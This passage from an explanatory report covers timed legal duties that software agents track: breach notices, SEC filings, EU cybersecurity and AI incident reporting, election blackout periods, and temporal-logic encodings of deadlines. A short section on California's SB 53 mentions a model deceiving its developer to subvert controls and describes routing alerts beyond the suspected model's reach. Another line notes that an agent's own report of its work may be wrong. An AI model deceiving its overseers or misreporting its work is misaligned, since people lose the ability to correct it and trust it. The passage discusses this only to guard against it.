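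If a company's executives decide at 4 p.m. on Friday, September 4, 2026, that an attack is material, the company has four business days to file a Form 8-K. The following Monday is Labor Day, so the filing is due on Friday, September 11, instead of Thursday. The SEC's electronic system accepts forms until 10 p.m. Eastern time, but it normally gives a Form 8-K submitted after 5:30 p.m. the next business day's date. The company should therefore file by 5:30 p.m. on September 11, just over seven days after the decision.

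Under the form's rule for decisions made outside business days, the period begins on the next business day and includes it. If the executives had decided on Saturday, Tuesday would still be the first day and September 11 would still be the deadline. A routine that moves the Saturday decision to Tuesday and then adds four business days gives Monday, September 14, which is too late. September 14 would be correct if the executives actually decided on Tuesday. Putting off the decision over the holiday weekend would therefore give the company three more calendar days, but it might later have to justify the delay.

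The SEC also lets companies disclose in phases. If a company doesn't yet know some of the required details when it files, it must say so and amend the filing within four business days after it determines them or they become available. The only real suspension of the deadline is when the U.S. Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and extensions are possible.

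If the Munich hotel chain also had shares listed in New York, one attack could start both clocks. The GDPR notice would be due on Monday whether or not the attack mattered to investors, while the SEC filing might be due weeks later or never. A company has much better reason to let an agent send the GDPR notice than the SEC filing, because an early notice goes to a regulator and is easy to correct, but an early filing is public and can move the share price.

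### Three reports on one incident

The EU's two main cybersecurity laws each require a series of reports, the first of which contains very little information. NIS2, a directive from 2022, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as routers and software.

| Duty | Early warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
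|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, significant incident | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | One month after the fuller notification |
| Cyber Resilience Act, actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | 14 days after a fix or other mitigating measure is available |
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | One month after the fuller notification |

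Suppose a router manufacturer learns at 5:30 p.m. on Friday that attackers are using a flaw in its product. Under Regulation 1182/71, the early warning is due by 6 p.m. on Saturday. The working-day provision doesn't extend this 24-hour deadline, because it applies only to periods of two days or more. The fuller notification is due on Monday evening, subject to the same doubt as in Munich. The final report has no due date yet, because its 14 days start only when the manufacturer has a fix or a workaround. The register needs an entry for that report with the trigger date left blank, and the agent must fill in the date when the engineers release the patch.

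The final report on an incident is due within a month of the organisation submitting its fuller notification, so notifying a day early also brings that deadline forward. Software that calculates all three deadlines from the moment of awareness will get the last one wrong.

Under NIS2, an incident is "significant" if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. For cloud providers and some other digital services, a Commission regulation sets numeric thresholds for part of this test, such as a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it. An agent that matches network traffic to a known attack might have such evidence, but a researcher's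 demonstration that an attack is possible would not be enough.

NIS2 is a directive, so organisations follow the national laws that implement it, and many member states missed the October 17, 2024 deadline for passing them. The Cyber Resilience Act applies directly. Its reporting duties start on September 11, 2026, and most of its other duties start on December 11, 2027.

Organisations may have to report the same incident separately under the GDPR and NIS2. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Commission wanted one EU-level portal for such reports, but the Council prefers a national entry point in each country. A shared entry point would reduce the number of forms, but each law would keep its own trigger, so an agent would still need a separate clock for each.

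### Incidents that AI developers must report

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

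The definition of a critical safety incident makes the trigger hard to detect. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could discover a theft in March and face no 15-day deadline until it learned in June that someone had used the model to hurt people. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Two engineers could read the same log and disagree about whether that has happened. If one of the developer's own models reviews the logs, alerts should reach a person by a route that the model under suspicion cannot alter.

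New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 started the clock when a developer learned of an incident or learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and her office described the deadline as 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred". Under the bill's original wording, the clock could start before the developer had concluded that there was an incident. The wording from Hochul's office is closer to the SEC's trigger and leaves more room to delay. A developer should program the deadline from the enacted text, as amended, and could safely count from the earlier moment.

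Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Like the GDPR, the article allows an incomplete first report.

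The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (the organisation using the system) becomes aware. If a hospital learns of an injury on March 1 and tells the provider on March 12, the provider might have four days left. But the phrase might apply only when the deployer has to make the report itself. A provider can avoid the question by contractually requiring its customers to tell it at once.

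It is also unclear how much of Article 73 applies yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the EU institutions agreed on a new timetable for rules on high-risk systems in areas such as biometrics and employment. Cornelißen notes that the postponement has been in force since July. The main high-risk duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, which was originally due to start applying on August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk appear to be among those postponed, and Article 73 may cover few systems until they apply.

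Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through five for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 for serious harm to health. These are commitments that help signatories demonstrate compliance, so the register should mark them differently from deadlines in the Act itself.

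### When an agent sees the evidence before any person does

Suppose the Munich hotel chain has an agent watching its logs. At 5:30 p.m. on Friday, the agent finishes its checks and writes a report listing the copied files and the guests affected. Nobody opens the report until 9:20 a.m. on Monday. If the agent's finding made the company aware, the notice is due at 6 p.m. on Monday. If awareness began when the manager read the report, the notice is due 64 hours later, at 10 a.m. on Thursday.

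The EDPB's guidelines offer some support for starting the clock on Thursday. They mention log analysers as a source of alerts, and an alert begins a period of investigation in which the company may not yet be aware of a breach. They also call for staff to report a detected breach "upwards to the appropriate level of management", which suggests that the company becomes aware when people who can act on the breach learn of it.

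But that guidance fits software that flags an anomaly and leaves a person to investigate. The hotel's agent has already done the investigation for which the EDPB allows extra time. The controller is also the company, not its security manager, and the test is whether the company has a reasonable degree of certainty. A company that deploys an agent to detect breaches would find it awkward to argue that it did not know what the agent found.

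Much may depend on how reliable the agent is. If nine in ten of its confirmed findings have proved correct, the company will struggle to explain why the latest one left it uncertain. If only one in fifty has, the report is closer to an ordinary alert. Neither the GDPR nor the EDPB's test specifies how reliable the agent must be for its report to start the clock. Even if Thursday is the correct deadline, a regulator could still fault the hotel for leaving the report unread over a weekend, either as a failure to act on an alert in time or as a sign of poor security measures.

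If an outside supplier runs the agent as a processor, the hotel is in principle aware once the supplier has informed it, but it is unclear whether an automatic message to an unattended inbox counts. The supplier has its own duty to notify without undue delay, so it should make sure that somebody at the hotel has received the warning.

The US health privacy rules under HIPAA treat a breach as discovered on the first day that any member of the organisation's workforce, or any agent of the organisation, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. "Agent" here means a person or firm with legal authority to act for another, so software probably doesn't qualify. Even so, a hospital that left a detailed breach report unread all weekend would find it hard to show reasonable diligence.

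Under the SEC's rule, an agent's severity rating probably isn't a materiality determination unless the company has given the agent authority to make one. Item 1.05 refers to a determination "by the registrant", meaning the company, whereas some other items on the same form name the board or authorised officers. The agent's report could still mark the discovery of the incident, after which the company must decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material. The report's timestamp would then be evidence of how long the company waited.

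Until regulators or courts settle the matter, the cautious course is to work to the earlier deadline, as with an incomplete takedown request, and to alert a person immediately. If that person disagrees about when awareness began, the register should keep both times, since models can also misidentify the event that starts the clock. For GDPR notices, the company could authorise the agent to send a brief first notice if nobody has responded by Monday afternoon. If that notice is mistaken, the company can correct it without penalty.

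## Election periods in which publishing or advertising is restricted

An agent that handles breach notices can err on the side of acting, but an agent complies with an election blackout period by holding content back. The main danger comes from instructions that people gave earlier. A campaign worker may lawfully queue a post on Monday, but the same post may be illegal when the scheduling software publishes it on Tuesday evening, when nobody is watching and the model isn't running.

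| Rule | Period | What it restricts | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, section 126 | 48 hours ending when polls close | Election matter displayed in the polling area | In force |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Last three months before a vote | Political advertising services for most sponsors from outside the EU | In force, and fully applicable since October 10, 2025 |
| South Korea, Article 82-8 | 90 days before election day until election day | Realistic AI-generated campaign material | In force for the June 2026 elections, despite a constitutional complaint |
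| California, AB 2839 | From 120 days before an election | "Materially deceptive" election content | Struck down by a federal court in August 2025 |

### India's 48 hours of silence

Section 126 of India's Representation of the People Act, 1951 bans public meetings about an election and the display of "election matter" in a polling area during the 48 hours before polls close. Election matter is anything "intended or calculated" to influence the result, according to The Leaflet, an Indian legal news site. A breach can lead to two years in prison.

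The silence period is counted back from the hour polls close, which varies from place to place. In Assam, polls closed at 5 p.m. on April 9, 2026, so the 48-hour period began at 5 p.m. on April 7. An agent that stores only the polling date cannot calculate when the period starts.

It is less clear which media the ban covers. The Morung Express' *ECI bars exit polls from April 9 to 29* (2026) says it applies to display by "television or similar media", and a lawyer could argue that a text post on a phone is neither. But Business Today's *ECI tightens watch on unlawful social media content ahead of 2026 polls* (2026) reports that the Election Commission told print and social media as well as broadcasters to observe the silence. The Commission also reads the content test broadly. It told broadcasters to avoid anything that "may be construed" as promoting a party or candidate, according to News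 On AIR's *Election Commission issues advisory for media on silence period and exit polls* (2026). An agent should use this broader test, because the Commission's officials will act on any complaint.

The Election Commission of India (2026) reported that it had acted on more than 11,000 social media posts and links since announcing the spring elections on March 15. That total includes breaches of the campaign code and false stories about the voting process, so it does not show how many posts violated the election silence period.

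### A post scheduled for 13:00 UTC

The Election Commission of India's *General Election to Legislative Assembly of Bihar* (2025) set voting in that state for Thursday, November 6, and Tuesday, November 11. If polls in the first group of constituencies close at 6 p.m. on the Thursday, the silence period there begins at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, November 4. Indian time is five and a half hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so the period begins at 12:30 UTC. A campaign post scheduled for 13:00 UTC that Tuesday would appear at 6:30 p.m. in Bihar, half an hour into the silence period, and would be unlawful.

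Ordinary mistakes would let that post through. Software that treated "18:00" as UTC would start the ban five and a half hours late. Software that stored India's UTC offset as five hours instead of five and a half would start the ban at exactly 13:00 UTC, and would still release this post if it blocked only posts *after* the start.

A campaign consultant in New York who schedules a post for 8 a.m. local time every day could get the same result without any software error. Through Saturday, November 1, the post appears in Bihar at 5:30 p.m. American clocks go back that Sunday and Indian clocks don't, so from then on it appears at 6:30 p.m., after the deadline instead of just before it.

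Delays can also push a post into the restricted period. If a post fails at 5:58 p.m. because of a network error and the software retries at 6:03, the retry breaks the law. A scheduler that may run tasks up to half an hour late, as Claude Code's may with recurring tasks, can cause the same violation.

The check before each release therefore has to compare the actual time with the current election calendar. An earlier check, when somebody queues the post, is still useful as a warning. The agent also needs a task at the start of the silence to pause running ads by 6 p.m., because an ad that began on Monday is displayed again each time somebody sees it on Tuesday night. Old posts that remain on a candidate's page are a harder case, which a person should decide in advance. The agent still has to carry out takedown orders that arrive during the silence, since removing a post publishes nothing.

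### When the date, the place or the audience changes

Suppose on Wednesday morning the Commission postpones Thursday's poll to Monday, November 10, with the same closing hour. The silence now runs from 6 p.m. on Saturday to 6 p.m. on Monday. The agent can release the posts it was holding, but it can no longer lawfully publish a post queued for Sunday at noon. It has to recheck the whole queue whenever the election calendar changes.

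The postponement probably does not excuse a post published on Tuesday at 6:30 p.m., because when it appeared, polling was still due to close on Thursday at 6 p.m. The publisher could argue that the law counts from the poll that eventually took place, but nobody should rely on that argument when planning.

When voting takes place in phases, the silence period starts at different times in different districts. Under the real Bihar calendar, a party could advertise on Wednesday, November 5 in a district that voted the following Tuesday, but not in one that voted the next day. If polls closed at 6 p.m. in both phases, silence in the later districts began at 6 p.m. on Sunday, November 9. An online platform may be able to separate the two audiences by location, but a television channel that reaches the whole state cannot.

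India's ban on exit polls, in section 126A, applies regardless of these local intervals. For the April 2026 elections, it ran continuously from 7 a.m. on April 9 to 6:30 p.m. on April 29, News On AIR reports, although some states had finished voting on the first day. The agent must therefore distinguish exit polls from surveys of how people intend to vote. Outside the 48-hour silence, it could publish a survey of voting intentions, but it had to withhold exit poll results for up to 20 days.

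An agent publishing to several countries needs to check each country's rules separately. France bans online election propaganda from midnight at the start of the day before the vote, while Germany has no general silence day. A party's post about a European Parliament election could therefore be legal in Berlin and illegal in Strasbourg on the Saturday before a Sunday vote. If the platform can withhold the post from France alone, the agent can publish it in Germany. Otherwise, the agent has to follow the French ban in both countries.

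### The EU's three months and last month

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) does not change national election silence periods, but it restricts who may buy political advertising. In the three months before any election or referendum in the EU, from local to Union level, a company may provide political advertising services for that vote only to sponsors who declare that they are eligible. Eligible sponsors are EU citizens, permanent residents with the right to vote in it, and EU-based organisations that foreigners do not ultimately control. Control by foreign permanent residents who can vote in it does not disqualify an organisation. Countries may set stricter rules.

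The restriction applies to providing the service, which includes displaying the ad. If an American company books a campaign four months before a vote, the publisher should stop the ads three months before the vote, even though the booking was lawful.

Counting back in calendar months can produce a date that doesn't exist. Three months before Sunday, May 31 would be February 31. Many software libraries return February 28, but some roll the surplus days forward into March. Stopping the ads on February 28 is safer. If an election is called at short notice, the calculated start of the restriction may already have passed. According to the regulation's preamble, the restriction creates no obligations before the election is announced. The preamble also calls for governments to publish election dates on a Commission portal as soon as they announce them, which would give an agent an official calendar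 to check.

The regulation also sets shorter deadlines for other duties in the last month before an election. Publishers must process a notice about a possibly non-compliant ad within 48 hours if the notice contains everything they need. Companies that provide political advertising services must also answer an authority's request for information within 48 hours, instead of the usual eight working days. Both duties are less strict for smaller companies.

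If a notice arrives at noon on the Saturday before a Sunday election, the 48-hour limit expires at noon on Monday, after voting has ended. The publisher should not wait that long, because the general duty to handle notices "without undue delay" still applies. A scheduler should treat the opening of the polls as the deadline, although the regulation does not set one there.

### South Korea's ban on campaign deepfakes

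Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act prohibits making, editing, distributing, screening or posting AI-generated sounds, images or videos that are hard to distinguish from reality for election campaigning. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) notes that the ban applies even if the content is true, is labelled, and has the consent of the person shown. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won.

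Before the 90 days begin, such material is legal if it carries a clear "AI-generated" label, according to *Deepfakes, real votes*, a report on the 2026 campaign. Lawmakers agreed to this as a compromise. They tied the start of the full ban to the existing date after which politicians may not hold meetings to report on their work, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*.

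According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*, the ban for the local elections of June 3, 2026 began on March 5. March 5 began in Seoul when it was 10 a.m. on March 4 in New York, so an agent using New York's date would have started 14 hours late. The ban covers "posting", so leaving up a labelled video that a campaign uploaded in February might also violate the ban, and the cautious course is to take the video down before March 5.

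When a snap election is called, a restricted period counted back from election day can begin before anyone knows about the vote. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol on April 4, 2025, and the election was held 60 days later, on June 3. A 90-day period before that vote would have begun on March 5, before the presidency was vacant. The quoted wording of Article 82-8 has no equivalent of the EU's explanation, but it would be hard to justify punishing someone for a campaign video posted before anyone knew there would be an election. An agent could sensibly start applying the ban when the vacancy arises.

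An agent also has to decide whether a picture is a deepfake. *Deepfakes, real votes* describes a dispute in May 2026 over a photo, taken from behind, of a man in a party jacket who resembled a candidate. Officials in the report say that manipulated content spreads quickly, often in closed online spaces, and that this shows the limits of enforcement.

The reported penalties seem to come from related rules rather than the 90-day ban itself. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) reports that two people were fined 5 million won each. The election authority announced these fines more than two months before the 2026 ban began, and they are below the ban's minimum, so they were probably for missing labels. In December 2026 a court in Ulsan announced a fine of 2 million won for a would-be candidate whose deepfake video suggested they had appeared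 on the cover of *Time* (이, 2026, *“타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*). The offence was spreading false information, which is also illegal outside the 90 days.

### California's 120 days

California's AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing materially deceptive audio or video about elections, starting 120 days before a vote. For content about election officials or voting equipment, the ban continued until 60 days after the vote. The law covered fake recordings that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and it allowed anyone who received one to sue. Parody was legal only with a disclaimer.

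Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, challenged the law in court with the satirical site The Babylon Bee and others. The judge blocked most of it on October 2, 2024, about two weeks after it took effect and during the presidential campaign. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the whole law and granted a permanent injunction, for reasons that did not depend on the length of the restricted period. The court accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that the state had not chosen the least restrictive means. It also found that the law was too vague and that it discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not those that flattered one.

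A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content. The same judge ruled in August 2025 that it conflicted with Section 230, the US platform-immunity law.

A duty register should keep both laws with the status "blocked" and the date of the ruling. If somebody deleted the entries and a higher court later revived the laws, the agent would have nothing to reactivate. An agent that read only the statute book might keep suppressing parody under a law the state cannot enforce.

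### Advertising pauses that platforms imposed on themselves

Before the US election of November 3, 2020, Facebook (now Meta) stopped accepting new political ads on October 27 but let ads that had already run keep running. Its software therefore had to check whether each ad had been shown to anyone before the cut-off. Facebook acknowledged that technical flaws had wrongly halted some ads, and Joe Biden's campaign complained that thousands of its ads were blocked. After polls closed, Facebook paused all US political ads until March 2021, with an exception for Georgia's Senate runoffs.

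Some political ads also ran despite the pause. From July 2020 to February 2021, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues tracked all 215,030 Facebook pages that had recently run political ads (*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, 2022). Because Facebook's data service for researchers left out ads that the company had not recognised as political, they collected each page's active ads from the public Ad Library website, aiming to visit every page once a day. They gathered 33.8 million ads.

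The researchers then examined ads that buyers had not declared political, which Facebook had to judge itself. Facebook flagged about 72,700 of these ads as political within 14 days of their first activity, but an estimated 55% of the flagged ads were not political. It missed 116,963 ads from clearly political advertisers, so it caught only about 22% of the undeclared political ads. Even during the US pause, advertisers with a record of violations kept running undeclared political ads.

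The researchers derived the 55% figure from ads they labelled by hand in the US, then applied it worldwide. The audit could not include ads that Facebook rejected before they ran, so it understates how much the company caught overall. But it also left out pages that had never run a recognised political ad, and these may have run political ads that Facebook missed. Facebook missed 0.85% of the ads from clearly political pages in the US and up to 45% elsewhere.

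The audit covers software from 2020 and 2021, so its error rates are a poor guide to what a current model would catch. Meta brought back its ban on new ads for the last week of the 2022 and 2024 US campaigns. In the EU, Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in autumn 2025 because of the new regulation. This spares them the three-month check on sponsors, but they still have to recognise political ads that buyers don't declare, as does any platform that restricts political ads by date.

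### The free-speech objection and the reply to it

Critics object that blackout rules silence lawful speech when voters most want to hear it. Open Net Korea, which campaigns for free expression online, filed its constitutional complaint against the deepfake ban in October 2025. It argues that the ban prohibits satire, truthful reconstructions and the use of an invented face to avoid retaliation, and that the older offence of spreading false information already covers harmful fakes. The Ulsan conviction gives that last argument some support.

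The best reply is that someone who publishes a false claim on the eve of a vote may leave the other side no chance to answer it, and a conviction months later comes too late for the voters who believed it. A flat ban lets officials ask for removal without first proving that a video is false. The Leaflet adds that voters also have an interest in a quiet period, although it concedes that social media makes this hard to secure. If anonymous accounts keep posting during that period, the ban mostly restricts the broadcasters who comply with it.

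This reply is fairly strong for a 48-hour ban but much weaker for one of 90 or 120 days, when opponents and journalists have weeks to expose a fake. On November 26, 2026, South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down an old rule against distributing election leaflets in the 180 days before a vote. The case involved a person prosecuted over leaflets handed out two days before Seoul's 2021 mayoral election. The court objected that the rule restricted even speech that did not clearly harm fairness, and did so for a long time, reports 곽 (2026) in *헌재 "'선거 180일전부터 문서 살포 금지' 舊선거법은 위헌"*. Parliament had already shortened the period to 120 days in 2023, and the ruling left the 120-day rule in force.

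Blocking all political content to be safe also harms campaigns, because a lawful post is useless to them after the polls close. An agent should flag doubtful posts well before the blackout begins, so that a person can approve them while publishing is still legal.

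## Writing a timed duty so that software can track it

A calendar would store the New York photograph, the Munich hotel's breach notice and Bihar's election silence as entries with an end time, but reaching that time has a different legal effect in each case. If the photograph is still online, the platform has broken the law and must still remove it. If the hotel has not sent its notice, it must now send one with reasons for the delay. If a party in Bihar has published nothing, it has complied and can start posting again.

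Logicians study such differences in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) combines this logic with a logic of time in which each moment can have several possible futures. In systems of this kind, a breach occurs if the deadline arrives before someone has done the required act. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (*Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, 2007) object that this leaves open what happens to the duty after the breach. For example, a customer who misses a payment date still has to pay, but a baker who fails to deliver a cake in time for a wedding has no reason to deliver it afterwards.

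Their own system uses separate rules for the start of a duty, its end and its breach. When a customer receives an invoice, a duty to pay begins, with no end date. Payment ends it. If the duty is still in force on day 31, the customer is in breach. A customer who receives the invoice on day 0 and pays on day 20 has no duty from day 21, so the breach rule never applies. A customer who never pays is in breach on day 31 and still owes the money, which software would miss if it dropped a task once its due date had passed.

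The rules are also defeasible, meaning a stronger rule can override them. An exemption or suspension can therefore cancel a deadline without the system treating the missed date as a breach.

### Achieving a result, maintaining a state and acting at a set moment

Paying an invoice is an achievement duty, because one act at any time before the deadline is enough. A maintenance duty requires a state to last for a whole period. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a customer must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account and is in breach as soon as the balance turns negative. Most bans with an end date are maintenance duties too, since they require someone to refrain from an act until that date.

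A duty to act at a set moment doesn't allow early or late performance. Suppose a court orders a news site to publish a correction at 9 a.m. on Monday. The 2007 system can express this as a period that starts and ends at the same instant. Real software also needs a tolerance, because no program publishes at exactly 9:00:00. If the order doesn't give a tolerance, somebody has to choose one.

Permissions can also expire, such as a customer's right to return goods within 30 days. One party's permission often implies a duty for another party. The DSA gives users at least six months to complain about a removal, so the platform has a maintenance duty to keep accepting complaints for that long.

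Governatori and colleagues classify deadlines by whether the rule is an obligation or a permission, whether it concerns achievement or maintenance, whether a breach carries an explicit sanction, and whether the rule persists after the deadline. They find that nine of the sixteen combinations make sense.

### Early performance and what a breach leaves behind

Suppose the man who posted the photograph deletes it at 9 p.m. on Friday, forty minutes before the woman's request arrives. Software that counts only a removal made after the request would report a breach on Sunday night, although the picture had been offline all weekend. Checking whether the picture is offline avoids this error. A search for copies that was run before the request is less useful, because someone may have uploaded another copy since.

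The rule therefore has to state whether early performance counts. *Monitoring the GDPR*, by Arfelt, Basin and Debois, translates parts of that law into formulas that a program can check against a log. Its rule on telling people about data collection can be met by information that the company gave earlier.

The duties to remove content and to send a GDPR notice still apply after their deadlines pass. A notice that must reach the other side 21 days before a hearing is different, because sending it late cannot give them the full 21 days.

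A breach can also create a secondary duty. The customer who pays late may owe a fine, which can have its own deadline and penalty. Under the GDPR, the secondary duty is to explain the delay. The FTC has to bring a case before the US takedown penalty is owed, so an agent should not record a debt of $53,088 at hour 49. Sometimes a breach instead releases the other party, so the couple may not have to pay for the cake.

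### Three legal duties in metric temporal logic

To check a log automatically, engineers need to state how far apart two events may be. Ordinary temporal logic expresses only their order. Metric temporal logic adds distances in time. Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues (2017), in *Timed Temporal Logics*, give this example:

`G( problem → F≤5min repair )`

It requires a repair within five minutes of any problem. The formulas below use these symbols:

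| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G x` | *x* is true now and at all later times |
| `G24h–72h x` | *x* is true at all times from 24 to 72 hours from now |
| `F x` | *x* is true now or at some later time |
| `F≤48h x` | *x* is true at some time in the next 48 hours |
| `O>72h x` | *x* was true at some time more than 72 hours ago |
| `x → y` | if *x*, then *y* |
| `¬x`, `x ∧ y`, `x ∨ y` | not *x*; *x* and *y*; *x* or *y* |

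Some authors write a square for `G` and a diamond for `F`, as in the specification pattern *Bounded Response*.

The takedown duty could look like this:

`G( valid_request(r) → ( F≤48h offline(r) ∧ F≤48h copies_handled(r) ) )`

The letter *r* stands for one request. Without it, removing one picture would satisfy the rule for every request open at the time. The formula has two `F`s because a single `F` around both conditions would require them to be true at the same instant. The formula would accept a picture that went offline for one minute on Saturday, so the definition of "offline" has to exclude temporary hiding.

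The GDPR notice needs two formulas, where *b* is one breach:

`G( aware(b) → F≤72h ( filed(b) ∨ low_risk(b) ) )`

`G( ( first_notice(b) ∧ O>72h aware(b) ) → reasons(b) )`

The first formula holds if, within 72 hours of awareness, the authority receives the notice or someone decides that the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The second holds if any first notice sent after that includes reasons for the delay. Breaking the first formula isn't always unlawful, because the 72-hour limit applies only "where feasible". If the first formula is broken, the software should ask a person whether the delay was justified, and it should hold back any late notice that lacks reasons.

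For the election silence, suppose an agent in Bihar loads the rule at 6 p.m. on Monday, November 3, and polls close at 6 p.m. on Thursday:

`G24h–72h ¬publish`

This bans publishing from 6 p.m. on Tuesday until polls close. A version closer to the statute is `G( publish → ¬F≤48h polls_close )`, which forbids publishing whenever polls will close within the next 48 hours. Unlike the fixed hours, it would still be correct if the election were postponed. But a program can apply it on Tuesday only if it has a reliable election calendar. With only a log of past events, the program would not detect Tuesday's breach until polls closed on Thursday.

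### When a breach becomes provable

If a law required a platform to remove a picture "eventually", nobody could prove a breach while the platform was still operating, because even after ten years it could still remove the picture the next day.

Computer scientists call a requirement that something eventually happen a liveness property. As Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç explain in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, no finite record can show that such a requirement has been broken. If a system breaks a safety property, by contrast, a finite record is enough to prove it. Arfelt and colleagues wrote the GDPR's limit on storing data as a duty to delete collected data eventually, and concluded that no program could monitor it.

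With a 48-hour limit, the platform can still comply at hour 47. If the picture is still online after hour 48, removing it later can't meet the deadline. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a duty to respond within a fixed time behaves in many ways like a safety property because time keeps advancing.

Careless drafting can lose this advantage. If an engineer wrote the GDPR duty as "notify within 72 hours, or eventually notify with reasons", a breach could never be proven, even if the company never notified anyone. Splitting the duty into two formulas avoids the problem.

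The checking program also has to keep track of time between log entries. If the last log entry is from 3 p.m. on Sunday and the program evaluates its formulas only when a new entry arrives, it will report nothing at 9:40 p.m. Bouyer and colleagues show that whether a formula is true can depend on whether the system is observed continuously or only at its events. A simple remedy is to write the time to the log every minute.

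Even with a working clock, proof of a missed removal arrives only when it is too late to comply. The platform can get a useful warning by adding an internal rule with an earlier limit. If human review takes five hours, the rule could be:

`G( valid_request(r) → F≤43h ( offline(r) ∨ escalated(r) ) )`

A failure to escalate the case then becomes certain at hour 43, with just enough time left for the review.

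Bans are easier to enforce than timed duties, because software can refuse to release a post. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) distinguishes between actions that a supervising program can cause, suppress or only observe. The program can suppress a post if the publishing system requests permission first, and it can cause a removal if the platform gives it a tool for that. It can at best observe that a manager is aware of a data breach.

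### One entry in the duty register

A formula is either true or false of a log, but staff also need to know what remains to be done. The duty register can hold both the rule and its current state. At 10 p.m. on Friday, the entry for the photograph might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Duty | Remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies |
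| Source | TAKE IT DOWN Act, with the version used |
| Kind | Achievement |
| Trigger | Valid request received Friday, 9:40 p.m., New York time |
| Open decision | Was the request complete? |
| Period and counting rule | 48 hours of elapsed time, weekends included |
| End time | Sunday, 9:40 p.m. |
| Suspension | None |
| Discharge | Picture offline and search logged |
| Early performance | Counts for the picture, but not for the search |
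| After a breach | Still owed; alert a lawyer |
| State | Pending |

The counting rule needs its own field because a formula's time limit may only approximate the legal one. Arfelt and colleagues allow 30 days for deleting data, although they read the law as allowing "at most one month". A month from July 5 ends 31 days later, on August 5, so their formula would treat a lawful deletion on that day as late. A month from January 31 usually ends on February 28, but the formula would accept a late deletion on March 1. It is safer to calculate the end time with code written for the legal rule and have the formula use the result.

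An entry can be in one of five states:

| State | What moves an entry into it |
|---|---|
| Pending | The trigger occurs, or a suspension ends |
| Suspended | A pause that the law recognises begins |
| Discharged | A check confirms the required result in time, or a ban ends without a breach |
| Breached but still owed | The end time passes without a result that is still required, or someone breaks a ban that is still running |
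| Breached | Someone performs the overdue duty, or the chance to perform it has gone |

If the platform removes the photograph late, the entry changes from "breached but still owed" to "breached" rather than "discharged". The platform has nothing more to remove, but the missed deadline stays on record.

The register must also specify whether a period resumes or restarts after a suspension. Suppose a provider receives a defective EU terrorist-content order at 2:10 p.m., asks for clarification at 2:30 and gets it at 4 p.m. If the one-hour period resumed, it would end at 4:40. Under the regulation it restarts, so it ends at 5 p.m.

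An agent's statement that it removed the picture should not be enough to mark an entry as "discharged". The register needs a separate check that the picture is offline, and the time of that check, because a query from Sunday noon does not prove that the picture was offline at 9 p.m.

The register should also store the reason for any failure. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system for emergency vehicles that ask traffic signals for right of way, which separates refusals caused by failed security checks, outdated evidence and late decisions. They also found that if the age limit for evidence is too short, every late decision is recorded as outdated evidence, so operators never see that lateness was the cause. A platform could make the same mistake by filing every missed removal under "request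 not verified", even when the removal tool had failed.

### Correcting a trigger after the deadline

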